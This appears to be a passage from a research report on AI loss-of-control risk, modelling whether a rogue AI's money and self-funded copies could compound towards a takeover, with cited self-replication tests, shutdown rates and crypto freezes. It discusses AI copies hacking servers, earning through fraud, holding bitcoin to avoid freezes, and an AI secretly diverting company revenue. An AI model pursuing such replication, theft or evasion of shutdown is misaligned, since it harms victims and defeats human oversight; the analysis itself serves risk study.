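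The wiki incident suggests that the approach can work. The Nightingale Collective's researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the public edit history and counted the posts without OpenAI's help. But the agents had made this easy by using names such as "OpenAIResearcher". The wallet payment would have been much harder for outsiders to identify as an AI's, because blockchain records don't show whether a person or an AI made a payment.

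Bollinger and colleagues accept that public evidence alone isn't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most useful records belong to companies, and an AI running on private machines leaves fewer traces. They haven't tested their methods on real incidents. The methods are most promising against an AI that is already using a lot of computing power, because someone would either have to pay for it or notice the missing capacity. An AI with money in a crypto wallet could leave almost no trace until it started spending it.

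## Whether an AI's gains would compound or level off

The known gains of AI agents are tiny next to the budget of even a poor state, but a small sum can become a large one if it keeps doubling. Suppose an AI needed $10 billion to take power. Nobody knows the real cost, so this figure is only an illustration. It is about ten times what the Russian state paid for Wagner's wages and bonuses in a year, and about 1% of annual American military spending. Starting from a sum *W*, the number of doublings it would take is

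$$\log_2\left(\frac{\$10\ \text{billion}}{W}\right)$$

| Starting sum | Doublings | Time at 20% a year | Time at one doubling every four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50,000, Marc Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal | 17.6 | about 67 years | about 6 years |
| $66 million, the reported peak of the linked wallets | 7.2 | about 28 years | about 2.4 years |

A human investor who made 20% every year for decades would be among the best in the world. The faster rate comes from a trend in what AI can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Money might not grow at the same rate, because an agent that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily earn twice as much.

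The growth rate matters more than the present gap. An AI that started with $50,000 and doubled it every four months would reach $10 billion about 22 years before one that started with $66 million and made 20% a year. Errors in the estimated cost of a takeover or in the AI's known resources matter less. If a takeover cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the AI would need another 3.3 doublings, which would take 13 years at the slow rate and 13 months at the fast one. An AI that had secretly kept ten times as much as anyone knows would be 3.3 doublings further ahead.

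It is hard to find a way to keep doubling money. The GOAT boom doubled the paper value of the wallets linked to Truth Terminal about ten times, but the collapse of agent tokens probably undid most of those doublings. A more dependable method might be self-funding replication, in which an AI uses what its existing copies earn to pay for running more copies.

### A simple model of replication

The idea that an AI's gains could compound was already part of AI safety testing in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, spend it on more computing power, install copies on new systems and change approach when a strategy fails. The paper warns that there might eventually be thousands or millions of copies.

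How fast they would multiply depends on four quantities. Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Setting up a new copy costs *s* dollars, and each day people shut down a share *h* of the copies. If the AI spends all its profit on new copies, their number grows each day by the fraction

$$\frac{r-c}{s}-h$$

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for an AI to keep itself going without a sponsor. Its revenue must cover its running costs, and it must create new copies faster than people take them down. In the formula, (*r* − *c*)/*s* is the rate at which the AI can afford new copies, and *h* is the rate at which it loses them. Qu and colleagues count computing, failed attempts and transaction fees as running costs, so *c* should include all three.

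If *r* stayed the same, the copies would multiply forever. But they would compete with one another for customers or victims, so each would earn less as their number *N* grew. A simple way to represent this is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{1+N/K}$$

Here *r*₀ is what the first copy earns when it has the market to itself, and *K* is the number of copies at which crowding has cut earnings in half. Growth stops when a copy's daily profit, *r* − *c*, only just pays for replacing the copies that people shut down, which costs *sh* per copy. Setting the two equal gives the ceiling:

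$$N^*=K\left(\frac{r_0}{c+sh}-1\right)$$

In an invented example, the first copy earns $30 a day and costs $20 to run, a new copy costs $200, people shut down 1% of copies a day and *K* is 10,000. The first copy's $10 daily profit pays for 5% of a new copy, so after the 1% losses the population at first grows by 4% a day, doubling about every 17 days. Growth stops at about 3,600 copies, when each copy earns $22 a day and its $2 profit is just enough to replace lost copies.

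The population would reach half its ceiling after about seven months and 90% of it a little over two months later, but someone watching its early growth might not foresee that limit. After four months there would be about 120 copies, still doubling at almost the original rate, and projecting that rate over a full year would give roughly two million copies.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the inputs:

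| Change to the example | Initial growth per day | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | about 3,600 copies |
| First copy earns $60 | 19% | about 17,300 |
| Running costs fall to $10 | 9% | 15,000 |
| *K* rises to 100,000 | 4% | about 36,400 |
| A new copy costs $400 | 1.5% | 2,500 |
| People shut down 4% of copies a day | 1% | about 700 |
| People shut down 5% of copies a day | 0 | no growth |

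Raising *K* tenfold makes the ceiling ten times higher without changing the initial growth rate. Early growth is therefore almost useless for predicting how large the population will get.

An AI could also replicate successfully and remain poor. At the ceiling, the AI in the example takes in about $29 million a year and saves none of it. If it stopped at about 1,700 copies, where crowding is milder, it could save about $2.3 million a year after replacing its losses. At that rate, it would need more than 4,000 years to reach $10 billion.

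### Living on a gift

A simulation in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) shows the difference between a gift and an income. Its servers share video files and follow fixed rules about money; they aren't language models. Each server has a bitcoin wallet, and every 12 hours its software decides whether to renew the server's lease or pay for a new server. A server about to run out of money sends whatever it has left to the richest server it can find.

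In one run, the researchers gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days. Servers began to expire on day 49, and all had expired by day 153. At €3.27 a day per server, the money covered about 3,000 server-days of rent, so a single server could have run for more than eight years.

In the other run, servers also received a regular income. For most of the 510 simulated days, between 40 and 80 servers were alive at a time, but about 160 of the 270 in the researchers' lifespan data lasted less than 80 days. A few rich servers paid for most of the replacements.

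Dogariu and Pouwelse's test is good evidence that the software works, but not that a fleet of servers like theirs could support itself. They invented the income and set it at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed to arrive. They also increased the total income as the number of servers grew, so the servers never had to compete for a fixed amount. The fleet levelled off only because they paused the income whenever it reached 60 servers, since their computer couldn't handle many more.

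Andreessen's $50,000 was also a one-off gift. Air and colleagues say that an A100, a data-centre chip powerful enough to run a fairly capable open model, rents for $1–2 an hour. At that rate, the gift would pay to run one copy of such a model for three to six years, or 100 copies for 10 to 21 days.

### What a copy might earn and cost

At $1–2 an hour, a copy on a single A100 costs $24–48 a day, somewhat more than the $20 in the example. At $24, with everything else unchanged, the population would grow by 2% a day and stop at about 1,500 copies. At $48, the first copy would lose $18 a day and could never pay for a second. A larger open model that Air and colleagues tested needs two chips more advanced than the A100, which cost $5–8 an hour, or $120–192 a day.

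Reliable figures for earnings are much harder to find. Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, did not come close to paying for its own computing. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who said on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, close to the invented $30, but it is one person's claim and ignores costs. Blogging would also get crowded quickly, since 10,000 such agents would publish 20 million posts.

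AIs might earn more from crime. In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR considered business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate someone such as a supplier to get a company to send them money. METR estimated that AIs with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. With $200 million a year, the AIs could rent one A100 for each of about 11,000 to 23,000 copies.

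That is many more copies than any test has produced, and METR's estimate is a useful warning that an AI might get its revenue from crime. But the 5% share is an assumption. The AIs would have to take it from experienced criminals while banks and companies tried to stop both. Doubling the number of copies also wouldn't necessarily double the revenue. Even if the AIs spent nothing, they would need 50 years to save $10 billion at $200 million a year.

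### Tests of copying

An AI that can afford another computer still has to be able to install a working copy of itself on it. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each at this, on a machine the systems could already access and didn't have to pay for. Eleven succeeded at least once.

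Air and colleagues set a harder test in 2026, in which the AI had to break into a server, copy a language model onto it and start the model so that it answered requests. The success rate rose quickly with newer models. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

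These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only about 15% of all runs. Leaving out refusals makes sense for judging what an AI could do if it wanted to copy itself, but not for judging how likely today's models are to try.

The Claude and GPT models copied an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs on a single A100 GPU. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others in different countries in less than three hours, after a single instruction.

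The targets were much easier than real ones, because Air and colleagues built each with one simple flaw and no extra defences, and told the AI where to find it. Few servers on the internet have chips powerful enough to run these models, and the researchers think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding one that is also vulnerable.

An AI that spreads by breaking into computers also has to succeed often enough to replace its losses. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its first attacks. At that rate, each copy would have to attack more than five suitable targets, on average, before someone shut it down. At Opus 4.6's rate, two would be enough. When the Qwen model's copies went on to attack new targets, their success rate fell to 9% and then 6%.

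The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar progress. In its replication tests, models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep new computing resources. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on tests of models from 2025, says the improvement had appeared only in simplified, controlled environments.

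AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it from its thresholds for stronger safeguards in 2026, and that OpenAI no longer lets it determine whether a model can be released. Test results indicate that models have become better at replicating, so a decline in that ability can't explain these changes.

### How quickly people would shut copies down

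In the example, the population stops growing if people shut down 5% of the copies each day. There is no direct evidence of how fast people would shut down AI copies, because nobody has reported a self-funding population of them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies on hacked machines lasted that long, people would remove about 7% of them a day.

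Copies on hacked machines could survive that loss, because they pay no rent. If each earned $30 a day, had no other running costs and still spent $200 on each new copy, their number would grow by about 15% a day. They would start dying out if people removed more than half of them every four and a half days or so. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents after about two and a half days, which would be fast enough. But that attack was unusually large, and a quieter one might last much longer.

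The rate of loss would probably rise with the number of copies, because more copies produce more bills, complaints and strange network traffic, which lead people to look harder for them. If the daily loss starts at 1% and rises by another percentage point for every 1,000 copies, the ceiling in the rented-computer example falls from 3,600 to about 1,760.

People could also remove many copies at once, because the copies would share weaknesses. All of Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers install new code from one online source without checking who approved it, so anyone who hijacked that source could take over every server. A single attack might not be enough, though. If it removed 90% of a small population growing at 4% a day, the remaining copies would make up the loss in about two months.

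Taking away the AI's money could work better than looking for its computers. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can block or confiscate them, and exchanges can refuse to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. But Marino and Juels explain that nobody can generally freeze a bitcoin wallet. An AI could avoid both measures by keeping bitcoin and buying only from companies that accept it. Qu and colleagues say that some providers of AI models and cloud computing already accept it.

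### Why growth might stop

An AI's income might dry up even if nobody tried to stop the AI. A small token's trading pool holds a limited amount of money, and a new way of making money soon attracts imitators. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, AI models earned less when they competed with one another. Copies of one AI might face tougher competition because they would all have the same ideas.

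Honest competitors could be an even bigger problem for a rogue AI. A customer who wants a report or some software can buy it from a company using an equally good AI, and competition between such companies would push the price down towards their running costs. In the example, a company's agent would need to earn $20 a day to cover its costs, but a rogue copy would need $22 because it also has to pay for replacing copies that people shut down. The company can also sign contracts, pass identity checks and get a discount for buying computing in bulk.

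Storing data on Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers costs about ten times as much as ordinary commercial storage, so the researchers expect the only customers to be people whose material is at risk of being removed elsewhere.

A rogue AI would therefore have its best chance in markets that honest companies avoid, which are mostly illegal. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue might drift into crime if that paid better. But victims complain and police investigate, so higher earnings from crime would probably come with more shutdowns.

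Accidents would also slow growth. An agent with a crypto wallet can lose its money to a trick or a mistake, as aixbt and Lobstar Wilde did. If copies of an AI shared one wallet, they could lose everything in one transaction. Separate wallets would limit the damage, but then a copy that ran out of money would depend on the others for more.

### Why the ceiling might keep rising

The ceiling depends on the AI's abilities and costs staying the same, which is the least plausible part of the model given recent history. A better AI could earn more from each job (raising *r*₀), take on new kinds of work (raising *K*) and run on cheaper chips (lowering *c*).

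If the first copy's earnings doubled to $60, running costs halved to $10 and *K* rose tenfold, the ceiling would rise from about 3,600 copies to 400,000. If the AI stopped at the most profitable number, about 124,000 copies, it could save about $670 million a year and reach $10 billion in 15 years instead of more than 4,000 years.

The AI wouldn't have to make all these improvements itself. If it ran on an open model, it could switch to a better one whenever a company released one. Its competitors and the people trying to catch it could do the same, so better models would raise the level at which its gains stop only if they helped the AI more than they helped everyone else. That seems most likely in the first months after a big improvement, before competitors and defenders have adapted.

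The copies might also improve through selection. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that copies that earned more or hid better would replace the others. Dogariu and Pouwelse gave their servers a trait that set how much money each kept in reserve before paying for another server, and that could change between generations. Servers with smaller reserves reproduced about 50% faster while income was coming in, and those with larger reserves did not survive better when it stopped. This shows that selection can favour some copies over others, though here it favoured spending sooner rather than earning more. Dogariu and Pouwelse suspect that larger reserves would have helped if the pauses in income had been longer.

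Qu and colleagues reply to several reasons for doubting that self-funding AIs will appear. They accept that such an AI can't yet support itself reliably, but say it would only need to be profitable in a narrow kind of work or for part of the time. They also think that cloud companies and governments could make these AIs rarer without eliminating them. Both points are good reasons to think some AI will eventually support itself. But an AI that survives on one small market is still far from having $10 billion, and neither point explains how it would keep finding new markets.

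The strongest reply is that even a few self-supporting AIs could matter, as early computer viruses did. An AI that supported itself for years would have time to wait for better models and learn from its mistakes. If its income from each market levelled off but it kept finding new markets, its total income could keep growing for a long time.

### Growth inside a company

Some income from AI work has grown very quickly. Anthropic says its annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It therefore doubled about six times in 19 months, or about once every three months. At $65 billion a year, the company takes in $10 billion about every eight weeks.

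This growth is even faster than the four-month doubling in the calculation at the start of this section, which makes it hard to argue that demand for AI work is too small to support rapid compounding. But revenue isn't profit, and Anthropic has to pay for staff and enormous amounts of computing. It also has investors, contracts and a legal identity, which a rogue AI would struggle to obtain. Although Claude does much of the work, the money belongs to Anthropic, and people decide how to spend it.

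An AI inside such a company wouldn't have to build its own business. If it could divert a thousandth of the revenue, it would get $65 million a year, about as much as the wallets linked to Truth Terminal were worth at their peak. But it would have to hide the theft from the company's accountants.
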